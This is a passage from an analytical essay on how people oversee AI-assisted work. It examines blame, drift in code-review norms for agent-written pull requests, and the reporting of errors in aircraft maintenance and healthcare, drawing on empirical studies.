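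Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), describes the opposite risk, that computer systems may weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. An overseer may face both problems in the same job, feeling little responsibility while the agent is working and then receiving all the blame when it fails.

### Does blame without control make people defensive?

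Critics of such arrangements often argue that they are counterproductive as well as unfair, because people who expect blame for things they can't control will protect themselves instead of improving their checks. A variation on the earlier example of a developer reviewing an agent's changes shows how this could happen. Each review takes $10 of the developer's time, and 2% of the changes contain an error. Suppose the developer loses $5,000 in bonuses whenever an error gets through.

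Suppose that 2% of an AI's changes contain an error, that the blame for each missed error costs the developer $5,000, and that reviewing a change takes $10 of the developer's time. If a review catches 70% of errors, it saves the developer an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $70, so the threat of blame encourages careful work. If the developer sees only a one-line description of each change and a review catches 5% of errors, it saves $5, which is less than it costs. Asking a manager to sign as well might also take $10 of the developer's time. If this shifts half of the blame to the manager, it saves the developer $50, even though it catches no errors.

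On this reasoning, blame improves checking only when the overseer has a good chance of finding the error and stopping it. The accountability experiments are consistent with this. Skitka's students had accurate instruments in front of them, and Le and Kunz's participants had the correct information to compare with the AI's output. Participants in both experiments could do better by trying harder, so neither experiment shows how blame affects people who can't.

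There is better evidence that blame can make people defensive. In David Studdert and colleagues' 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in fields with a high risk of lawsuits, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves. These doctors had considerable control over their patients' care, which suggests that people can become defensive even when they have control. Some of the extra tests presumably found real illnesses, so a defensive act can still be a useful check.

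The evidence does not establish the strong form of the argument, that blame without control makes people defensive rather than careful. To test it, researchers would have to vary blame and control separately. They could give some reviewers the full code and others a one-line summary, then penalise half of each group for missed errors. If the argument is right, penalties should lead reviewers with the full code to find more errors, and those with the summary to ask for more signatures or reject more sound work.

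## Professional standards and how they drift, with evidence from code review

A developer who feels fully responsible for a review still has to decide how much reviewing is enough, and most people learn that largely from their colleagues. A profession's norms include what people do, what they think their colleagues approve of, and what the written rules require, and these can differ. A company may require two people to approve every change, and its engineers may agree that a good reviewer reads every line, yet most of them may skim. The Amazon employees who said that engineers had skipped a required second approval were describing a gap between rule and practice.

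What other people do influences us even when we know what is right. In an experiment reported in 1990, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on windscreens in a car park. When litter already covered the floor, 32% of drivers dropped the handbill there, compared with 14% when the floor was clean.

### How a departure becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a damaged ring. They recorded and studied the problem, calculated that the ring had material to spare, and accepted the risk. After later flights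 came back safely, engineers stopped treating damage within the accepted range as a warning, and they compared worse damage with earlier flights instead of with the original design.

Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures and did not believe they were doing anything wrong. The departure from the original standard was obvious only to someone who compared that standard with the latest decision. Normalisation of deviance therefore differs from complacency, because the engineers looked at the evidence, sometimes closely, but had changed their view of what was acceptable.

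Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. It describes what Snook calls practical drift, a slow separation of practice from written procedure that nobody decides on. Planners write rules for situations in which several groups depend closely on each other. On most days the groups don't depend on each other that closely, so each adapts the rules to its own work and nothing goes wrong, but each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. In Iraq, the helicopter crews routinely stayed on one radio frequency while the fighters in the same area used another, which did no harm until the day of the shootdown.

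Either process could happen in a software team. A team might agree to merge agent-written tests without review, see no harm, and extend the exemption to riskier changes. Or a developer might stop running the agent's code, expecting a colleague to review it, while the colleague only skims it, assuming the developer has run it. But Vaughan and Snook each worked backwards from a disaster, which makes the path to it look more direct than it was. Many groups bend rules for years without an accident, and some of their shortcuts improve on rules that made little sense.

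Norms can outlast the people who set them, because newcomers copy what they find. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell demonstrated this in 1961 with an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. They planted stooges in a group to exaggerate the movement, then replaced the group's members one at a time. Estimates stayed inflated for about four or five rounds of replacement after the last stooge had left, then returned to what people report on their own.

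New developers learn the local standard partly from colleagues' comments on their code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to sort developers' online writing about code review. One source claims that a junior engineer's exchange with a senior colleague over one pull request shapes the junior's next twenty. If colleagues approve a junior's agent-written changes within minutes and without comment, the junior may learn that such changes need little review.

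### What an approval vouches for

A reviewer who approves a change tells the team that they have looked at it and found no reason to stop it. Agarwal and colleagues note that reviews also spread knowledge of the code, introduce newcomers to it, and control what enters the product. Reviewers have traditionally also been able to count on the author understanding the change.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) explains why reviewers can no longer assume that someone understood a change before submitting it. A person who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually fails unless they understand it first. An agent's change can pass the automatic checks without anyone understanding it, and reviewers have no comparable test of their own understanding. People also judge their own understanding poorly. In research Spinellis cites, students overestimated how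 well they could explain a sewing machine or a can opener. He probably overstates the contrast with the past, since developers copied code they didn't understand from websites long before AI, but a reviewer could at least ask those developers where they had found the code and what they had been trying to do.

When no human wrote the code, a reviewer who approves it can vouch only for what they have established, such as that the program handles a particular case correctly, and not that somebody had a good reason for writing it that way. It is also less clear how many people have checked the change. Agarwal and colleagues examined pull requests from 2,860 public GitHub projects that used agents, and averaged the results across projects. The person who opened the pull request was the only human to discuss it in 40.1% of agent-written cases, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Somebody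 else took part in about 25% of agent-written cases and 48% of human-written ones.

If the developer who started the agent counts as the author, independent review is about half as common for agent-written code as for human-written code. If the agent counts as the author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agent-written changes had one, a higher share than for human-written changes. A team that requires approval from someone other than the author can therefore follow its rule and still halve the number of people who look at the code.

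### Merged as submitted

In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) studied 1,664 merged pull requests that agents had written in Python for 197 projects. In 75.6% of them, the code did not change between opening and merging. In those that were revised, 9.9% of the new functions were deleted before the merge. The researchers wanted to predict which functions people would delete, so they did not examine how carefully anyone had reviewed the rest. Their results therefore don't show whether the unrevised pull requests needed changes.

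It also has no human comparison. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares pull requests written with Claude Code to human-written ones. About 55% of the 475 merged Claude Code pull requests were accepted without changes, and the amount of revision did not differ significantly from that for human-written pull requests. Merging without revision is also common when people write the code.

How often reviewers visibly intervene depends heavily on the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests and found no visible reviewer feedback or edits in 79.1% of them. People had visibly intervened in 29 of the 49 written by GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of the 167 written by OpenAI's Codex. Professional standards probably don't differ that much between users of the two products. More likely, some developers correct the agent's work privately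 before opening the pull request, and the public record doesn't show those corrections.

### Redundant code and friendly reviewers

Code can work perfectly and still fall short of a professional standard. Developers try not to write the same function twice, because someone who later fixes a fault in one copy may miss the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tested whether agents keep to this. A program scored how similar each new function was to each existing one in what it does, even if the wording differed. The redundancy of a pull request was its single closest match:

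redundancy = the highest similarity(f, g), for any new function f and any existing function g

Average redundancy was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, while standard measures of complexity hardly differed. Huang and colleagues calculated redundancy for only one project, crewAI, because the method takes a lot of computing power. The measure is also biased upward for pull requests with more new functions, because each function is another chance of a close match. An agent that adds more functions at a time would therefore score higher even if each one were no more redundant.

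Huang and colleagues also used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments from a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' work expressed less anger and disgust than comments on people's work, and were more often neutral or joyful, though also more often sad. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* goes further and says that reviewers feel better about approving such code, but the study did not measure how reviewers felt about approving it.

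The friendly tone may only reflect that many of the comments are instructions. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that about 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A classifier would probably label most instructions neutral, and few people express disgust to a program. To show that reviewers overlook redundancy, researchers would have to check whether reviewers objected to it in the changes that contained it.

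### Do reviewers change with experience?

The most direct evidence of drift comes from following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

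Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but commented as much as before.

Fewer review comments are weak evidence of falling standards, because a reviewer also comments less when there is less to criticise. The approval rate has a similar problem, since it is calculated per review, not per pull request. A change that gets two rounds of comments and then an approval contributes one approval in three reviews. If better code needs only one round of comments, it contributes one approval in two reviews, even though the reviewer applied the same standard.

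*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no decline in their comments, which were about as long at the end as at the start (17.5 words against 17.6) and no less specific or constructive. This is some evidence against habituation, because people who had stopped thinking would probably write vaguer comments. But analysing comments can't detect reviewers who approve without reading, since they leave no comments.

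Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their projects had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. The typical time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. Many projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then applied their normal rules to it.

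The two findings are compatible, because a project can require a review of every change while its reviewers become easier to satisfy. The studies also cover mostly different months. Practice and the rules may have moved in different directions.

Findings also depend on which projects a study compares. Duma and colleagues report that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Within projects that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, however, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written cases and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the 61.4% figure alone does not show that standards fell. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

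Fewer studies compare the same projects before and after they adopt AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Cursor coding tool, using similar projects that had not adopted it as a control. Output rose briefly, while code complexity and warnings from automatic analysis stayed higher. More flaws therefore reached the code, which could be because developers wrote more of them, reviewers caught fewer, or both.

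### What developers say, and whom they ask

Surveys of developers give a bleaker impression. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that in a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). In Sonar's own announcement, 48% said they *always* checked, so the other 52% would include developers who skip only trivial changes. A colleague may also review the code after the commit. In a survey by Cloudsmith, another software company, 67% said they actively reviewed code before releasing it.

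Both companies profit from worry about unchecked code. Their figures also don't show a decline, because nobody knows what the same developers would have said about human-written code five years earlier. More usefully, 38% of Sonar's respondents found AI-generated code harder to review than colleagues' code. Developers distrust AI-generated code more than they check it, which suggests that many still believe in a standard they don't keep.

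Developers may also have fewer chances to learn what their colleagues expect. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners. Some participants said they turned to language models before documentation or coworkers, though they still verified the answers. The survey was designed to describe a range of experiences, so it cannot show how common this is.

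Asking a language model instead of a coworker matters for norms because a coworker may pass on the team's experience and rules along with the solution. Someone who asks a colleague how to process a refund may hear that the last person to change that code charged customers twice, and that nobody on the team merges changes to it without a test. A language model may answer the question better but omit the warning. The colleague who would have been asked also loses the chance to learn what the other person is working on.

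People who see less of each other's work have to guess at each other's standards, and can guess wrong. An approval without comment looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or ten seconds. If developers see many quick approvals, they may conclude that nobody else reads carefully any more. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold to a standard but think the others don't. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students overestimated how comfortable other students were with heavy drinking. Over a term, male students' own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly thought was normal.

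This route to weaker norms is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in software teams. Teams can also write down what they used to pass on in conversation. GitHub's guide describes turning a personal checklist into a program that examines every change and blocks those with critical problems. The program preserves the checklist's rules and applies them more consistently than a tired colleague would, but a newcomer who sees only the program may never learn why the rules exist.

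### Testing drift against its rivals

Agents improved during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more code because there was less to reject. Yu and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from habituation by predicting each person's approvals from both the date and how many reviews they had done. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which seems to rule out a general improvement in agents. But experienced users also learn to write better instructions and to give agents the jobs they do well, so the code they review can improve as they gain experience, even if the agent stays the same.

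Data on defects would help more, but they are hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) found that people later modified agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the modifications were corrections. The lower rate could mean that the code was good or that people were afraid to change it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a re-analysis from November, says in its subtitle that measurement choices "decide the verdict". One such choice is whether to track individual lines or whole files, since a file counts as modified when anyone changes any part of it.

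Small changes are easier to approve, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests changed fewer lines on average than people's, although other studies have found otherwise. The difference in size might explain why agents' work merges faster. It does not explain the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found, because the typical size of a pull request stayed about the same. Pull requests could still have become easier to review, since a one-line change to a payment system can be harder to judge than a hundred lines of documentation.

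A study of merged changes leaves out the ones reviewers rejected. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that people merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and that the unmerged ones tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks. In the Python sample, three-quarters of merged changes needed no revision. If that rate held everywhere, only about 54% of all agent-written changes would have been merged without revision. This selection therefore explains part of the three-quarters figure, but less of the change within individual reviewers, because those counts included reviews of rejected work.

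A rise in volume can make a review standard impossible to meet, even if the developer still holds it. A developer with five hours a week for reviewing can spend half an hour on each of ten pull requests, but only seven and a half minutes on each of forty. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which is consistent with a growing backlog. Teams also pass some of the reviewing to machines. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated reviews have overtaken human ones in projects that adopt agents.

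Volume and drift are hard to separate because a heavy workload can lead to drift. A team that skims reviews during a busy month and sees nothing go wrong may keep skimming afterward. But among projects that merged some work unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This suggests that people were deciding where review mattered, although a faulty test can later let other faults through.

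Reviewers appear to approve agents' work more readily as they gain experience, but nobody has shown that they hold it to a lower standard. Most of these studies use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. AIDev ends in the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced the agents it covers.

### Data that would show a change in the standard

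Researchers could insert planted errors of equal difficulty into reviewers' work every few months, and record the length of each reviewer's queue. They would also have to ask what reviewers think of approving code unread, and what they believe their colleagues think. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Planted errors found with a long queue | Planted errors found with a short queue | View of approving code unread |
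|---|---|---|---|
| Better code, smaller changes or selection, with checking unchanged | As many as before | As many as before | Wrong |
| Volume | Fewer | As many as before | Wrong, but hard to avoid |
| Drift | Fewer | Fewer | Normal |

Reviewers who sensibly check a reliable agent less would find fewer planted errors, and so would reviewers whose standards have drifted. But sensible reviewers should keep their lighter checking mostly to low-risk code, and return to close reading if they learn that the agent has become worse. A team that has drifted would be slower to adjust to either the code's risk or the agent's decline, because its members no longer see light checking as a choice.

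Another test would be to compare developers who joined before agents arrived with those who joined later. The first group could be skimming against their own better judgement, while the second may never have seen closer review. If the newer group sets a lower bar even after researchers account for experience, the standard has probably changed. Looser checking might also spread to code that people write, but there is no sign of that so far. Approval of human-written changes fell in Yu and colleagues' projects, and the share merged without review held steady in Agarwal and colleagues'.

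## Error reporting and sign-off, with evidence from aircraft maintenance

To learn from an error, an organisation needs someone to notice it, attribute it to a cause and report it, and must then act on the report. If an overseer fixes a fault without reporting it, the organisation may go on using the procedure or software that caused it.

At one airline, ramp workers pushing a Boeing 767 back from the gate turned its nosewheel too far and broke the towbar. They told nobody, and the pilots discovered while taxiing that they could not steer. AIN (2015), an aviation trade publication, relays the case from safety reports held by NASA. Reports from worried mechanics led to the discovery that staff had broken 364 towbars in eight months. Ramp staff had asked for far fewer nosewheel inspections than there were broken towbars. Some were afraid to report a broken bar, and others had instructions to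 wait until the aircraft had left or the pilot found a problem.

A snapped towbar is easy to notice and its cause is usually clear, so the failure was at the reporting step. Errors in AI work can be much harder to notice and to trace to a cause, and the losses at each step compound. If people notice half of all errors, trace half of those to the right cause and report 40% of what they have traced, the organisation learns of 10% of its errors. Either reporting 80% of traced errors or noticing every error would raise that figure to 20%.

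### Just culture and psychological safety

People have good reason to stay silent about their mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, describes companies where a mechanic who left an oil filler cap unsecured could lose several days' pay or the job. Some people in aviation proposed a "blame-free" culture, but that could imply that nobody is ever accountable. Just culture is a middle course in which the employer does not punish honest mistakes, or even most rule-breaking, but still disciplines people for extreme violations.

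American airlines and repair stations can run error-reporting schemes in which a committee from the regulator, management and the union reviews reports and tries to correct the problem rather than assign blame. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, falsification or "intentional disregard for safety", and Hobbs points out that many routine shortcuts could fit the last description. AI adds another doubtful case, because a technician who accepts a program's diagnosis without making the checks in the manual may have made an honest mistake, broken a rule to save time, or both. A cautious technician will not report this until the employer makes clear how it would treat it.

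Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for asking a question, admitting a mistake or challenging a colleague. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School developed the idea, and *Psychological Safety Among Aircraft Maintenance Technicians*, from the Turkish technicians' association UTED, applies it to aircraft repair. Adopting a just-culture policy doesn't guarantee psychological safety, because the policy does little for a technician whose workmates shun anyone who reports them.

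In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Edmondson found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors. She concluded that these teams were more willing to discuss mistakes, not more likely to make them. A rise in error reports can therefore be a good sign.

### What a maintenance signature certifies

American rules require mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual, or other methods the regulator accepts. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this requirement as straightforward but complying with it as far from straightforward. When the job is finished, an authorised person signs the maintenance record. In the United States, that signature approves the aircraft for return to service, but it covers only the work performed. In Europe, the signer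 also certifies that they know of no problem that would endanger the flight.

A technician's signature certifies the repair more than the diagnosis behind it. Suppose a diagnostic program attributes a sensor fault to a pump. The technician replaces the pump exactly as the manual describes and truthfully signs for the work. The record shows a correct repair but not the program's mistake. The fault will probably return, but a different technician at another airport may be the one who handles it.

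Some errors stay hidden for much longer. In 1985 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 crashed, killing 520 people, because a repair crew had joined part of the rear pressure bulkhead incorrectly years before. The aircraft had made more than 12,000 flights and gone through six major checks since the repair. Hobbs notes that, after so long, it may be difficult to establish how an error came about.

When researchers asked staff at two American airlines whom they wrote logbook entries for, pilots put maintenance staff first, while engineers said they signed mainly for the regulator, then for pilots and other engineers. A record written to satisfy the regulator may meet the formal requirements but omit doubts that the next technician would find useful.

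Many tasks require a second person to inspect the work, but that person may not be independent. The companion handbook *Procedural Compliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) describes how an Air Midwest aircraft crashed on take-off in January 2003, killing everyone on board. A technician with no experience of the task had wrongly adjusted the controls that raise and lower the nose. The inspector supervising the job had let the technician skip steps, one of which would probably have exposed the mistake, and then also inspected the work. Someone who has decided that a step is unnecessary is unlikely to look for the error it would have caught. The same could happen to a developer who tells an agent which tests to skip and then approves its code.

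### Working around the manual

Technicians departed from procedures long before they had AI. According to Key and colleagues, failures to follow a procedure contribute to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events. The range is wide partly because researchers studied different databases, aircraft types and years. Most of these failures are unintentional, and 16% to 34% are deliberate.

The rate has held steady for about two decades, so these figures do not show that standards have fallen. They also don't show how much a shortcut increases the risk, because investigators look for departures from procedure mainly after something has gone wrong.

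Flight Safety Foundation's *Survey Assesses Safety Attitudes of Aviation Maintenance Personnel in Australia* (2000) reports that 69% of respondents to a 1998 survey thought they sometimes had to "bend the rules" to get a job done. Only 38% said that management discouraged shortcuts, while the others said that managers tolerated them or did not know about them. Respondents who had been involved in an airworthiness problem in the past year reported more shortcuts than average, but not more memory lapses or mistakes. This suggests that shortcuts are a hazard, although only 1,359 of the 4,600 people contacted replied, and they were describing their own behaviour.

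Some of the skipped steps are important safeguards. In another survey that Hobbs cites, more than 30% of airline maintenance staff said they had skipped a required functional check, such as running an engine, in the past year. Hobbs ranks functional checks above inspection by a second person, because running the engine shows whether it works, while an inspector has to spot the fault.

New technicians learn local norms from their colleagues. Hobbs's examples of harmful norms include signing for other people's work without checking it and loosening an extra component without recording it. In both cases, the next person to read the record will believe something false about the aircraft.

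This partly resembles normalisation of deviance, but some maintenance procedures were awkward from the start. In a survey of American technicians, only 18% agreed that the manual described the easiest way to do a job, and only 13% agreed that its writer understood how they worked. Managers expect technicians to follow every procedure, although everyone understands that doing so would cause delays. Key and colleagues mention that workers sometimes put pressure on management by following the rules to the letter instead of striking. Technicians who depart from an unworkable procedure may be using good judgement, but nobody rewrites the procedure if they don't report what they did.

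### Why technicians do not report

More than 60% of the Australian engineers surveyed in 1998 had corrected another engineer's error without documenting it, to protect the colleague from possible discipline. These corrections presumably made the aircraft safer but left their maintenance records less accurate. If three engineers separately fix the same valve assembly error without recording it, they may never discover that the drawing is confusing.

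Lam and Chan (2023), in *Technicians’ Attitudes to Report Unsafe Practices in Aircraft Maintenance*, asked 62 technicians at two large repair companies in the Asia-Pacific region about unsafe practices that they had known of and not reported. Thirty-eight said that there had been at least one, and they gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for not reporting | Technicians |
|---|---|
| Feared retaliation | 20 |
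| Did not expect anything to come of it | 8 |
| Thought it was not their business | 5 |
| Had no time | 2 |
| Did not know how | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

Difficulty with the reporting system explains little of this failure to report. Forty-eight of the 62 knew the procedure and 36 found the system easy to use, but only 20 had used it.

Lam and Chan stress that fear of retaliation was more common than retaliation, which only 11 of the 62 technicians said they had experienced. But most of the 62 had never reported anyone, so nobody had a reason to retaliate against them. Of the 13 who had reported another technician to a supervisor, five faced retaliation, as did three of the seven who answered the question about reporting a supervisor and three of the five who answered the one about reporting an engineer. These numbers are very small and the groups may overlap, but they suggest that the fear was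 realistic.

Reporting through the company's online system seems to have been safer than speaking to a superior. Nobody reported retaliation after using the system, though the paper lists 38 answers to that question and only 20 people said they had used it. Lam and Chan also attribute some of the silence to respect for hierarchy in Asian culture, but all their respondents were Chinese, so they had no comparison group.

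The way employers respond to errors can make mechanics even less likely to report them. Key and colleagues call the traditional response "blame and train", in which the company disciplines or retrains whoever did the work. They argue that most mechanics already know how to follow a procedure, so the training changes little, while the blame makes people less willing to report the next near miss.

### AI in the hangar

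Airlines now use AI to predict failures, plan repairs and inspect parts. An older study showed that some of this technology still needed improvement. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2022) compared 50 people from the engine maintenance industry with three automated systems. The people and systems looked for damage on compressor blades in photographs, in images from a borescope (a camera inserted into an assembled engine) and on the blades themselves.

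| What they inspected | People's accuracy | Automated system's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of single blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (image-processing software) |
| Borescope images | 63.8% | 47.4% (AI software) |
| Blades they could touch | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

Only the borescope software used AI, and it was a prototype, so its score is weak evidence about current products. The consistency results are more useful here. All three automated systems gave the same verdict when they inspected the same blade twice, while people agreed with their own earlier verdict only 82.5% of the time. A consistent system can repeat the same mistake on every engine in a fleet. The AI prototype, for example, detected no bent blades. But an investigator can reproduce such a mistake, which makes it easier to attribute once somebody has noticed it.

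Aust and Pons did not test people and software working together. An inspector who sees the software's result first may search differently, as the students may have done when they checked circuit boards after a robot.

*Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 102 people in the industry, conducted between June 2025 and February 2026. About 37% trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42% were neutral and the rest did not trust it. About 29% would trust an AI agent to decide without their intervention, and 23% would trust its decision as much as a person's. Sixty-four percent considered it extremely important to be able to override the AI and stay informed.

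Miller and colleagues also report that 72% were confident that AI could make accurate and timely decisions. That figure includes the 52% who chose "somewhat", the middle of five options. Only 21% were very or extremely confident, so the answers are more consistent with such low trust than the summary suggests.

These answers do not establish that aircraft technicians supervise AI closely. Only 36% of the respondents were technicians, while 33% were managers and 30% had other jobs. The Berlin experiments also found that stated attitudes are a poor guide to how much people check. The published results do not cover whether respondents had ever reported an AI error.

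Official advice is still general. Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, advise the FAA on tools that raise alerts, diagnose faults and recommend plans. Their guidance covers the FAA's own systems, including the upkeep of air traffic control equipment, but not airliner repair. The FAA's safety team addresses mechanics more directly. In *On Second Thought* (FAASTeam, 2026), the notice for a March 2026 talk, it tells them that software diagnostics "must be questioned, not assumed" to be right.

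Some people in the industry share this concern. At a maintenance conference that spring, Ryan Kee of the regional airline CommuteAir asked how technicians would know that information was wrong if AI had always supplied it. Stephen Snyder, who runs an aviation investment firm, also warned against overdependence. Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO* reports both views, but it also reports that Alice Belcher at Delta said machine learning had been part of the airline's maintenance work for almost a decade and helped staff find information faster. Kee and Snyder gave opinions about the future, not evidence that technicians had already become less careful.

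### AI errors in hospital and software records

Large databases of hospital safety incidents contain little about AI. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, explored Pennsylvania's database, the largest of its kind in the United States. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) has identified "very few" reports that name AI as a cause or contributing factor. It cautions that the true number could be higher, because staff may not mention AI or may not know that a device uses it.

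A survey by ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, suggests that even specialists have trouble recognising these errors. Most of its 124 respondents worked in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to establish how common such errors are, but because about a third of respondents were unsure whether they had seen one, a lack of reports is not good evidence that errors are rare.

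Errors also go unreported when overseers don't notice them, even if those overseers would willingly report them. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using a draft written by AI. When the draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it.

MedStar lets staff mark an incident as a possible AI problem, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because people may blame something else. A nurse who finds the wrong dose in a patient's notes may assume that a doctor typed it, when an AI scribe had misheard the conversation. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Duke Health is adding a similar mark to its incident reports, and people who understand AI will help review them. This could catch cases where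 the person reporting suspected AI, and perhaps some where they did not. ECRI has also opened a confidential channel for reporting AI errors and near misses, and it tells people who submit reports what its investigation found.

After a failure, software companies often conduct a "blameless postmortem", a written review of the causes that doesn't assign blame. The engineer John Allspaw linked the practice to just culture in 2012, when he worked at Etsy. But a postmortem usually follows an outage that users noticed. A reviewer who catches a fault in an agent's code normally just asks for a correction, and a defect that causes no visible failure may never prompt a review.

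People may also disagree about what caused an error, as they have over AI's part in Amazon's outages. A reference to AI was reportedly removed from an internal document about the outages. This made the document more accurate if AI had little to do with them, but hid the cause from people who could have acted on it if AI did contribute. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and the company's own engineers may find it almost as hard when an agent, a developer and an outdated instruction all contributed.

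None of this evidence shows whether AI has changed how readily people report errors. Neither ECRI's survey nor Pennsylvania's database compares reporting before and after hospitals adopted AI. Lam and Chan did not ask technicians about AI, and Miller and colleagues' published results do not cover error reporting.

Comparing the number of error reports before and after a company adopts AI would not show whether staff had become worse at noticing errors or less willing to report them. Suppose a repair company receives 30 reports in the year before it adopts AI diagnosis and 12 in the year after. If staff and software made 100 errors in each year, staff are noticing or reporting a smaller share of them. If errors fell from 100 to 40, staff are still reporting 30% of them. The company could distinguish these cases by planting known errors in the software's advice and counting how many of them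 staff report.

### Unclear fault, hidden use and quiet correction

AI could reduce error reporting by making it less clear who or what was at fault. When a technician fits the wrong bolt, a colleague knows what happened and has a good idea who did it. But if a program recommends the wrong repair, the cause could be a faulty sensor, poor training data, a badly worded question or a technician who misread the answer. Someone who is unsure whether an error occurred, or whose it was, can easily decide that it isn't worth reporting.

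People may also hide that they used AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. They may have good reason to. In experiments published the same year, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected others to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and that observers did judge AI users more harshly.

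Many aircraft technicians have long kept "black books", personal notebooks of unapproved technical data and shortcuts. A chatbot on a technician's phone could serve the same purpose. But the rules require approved methods, so a technician who reported the chatbot's bad advice would also have to admit asking for it. Investigators who don't know about the chatbot may blame the error on the technician's lack of knowledge and prescribe more training. Another technician could then ask the chatbot the same question and get the same wrong answer.

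Quiet correction may become more common because it is so easy. A doctor can delete a false sentence from an AI-written note in two seconds, while an incident report takes several minutes. The doctor may reasonably see the deletion as ordinary editing. But if the AI scribe repeats the mistake with other patients, a hundred doctors could each correct it once and think it a one-off, while a few others miss it. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's evaluation of AI, similarly says that AI can repeat an error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it.

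### Automatic records and no colleague to embarrass

Other features of AI could increase reporting. The Australian engineers who kept errors out of the record were protecting a colleague, but a program cannot lose pay, resent the person who reported it or take revenge. If people stay silent in large part because they fear harming a workmate or how the workmate might react, they should report a program's errors more readily than a person's.

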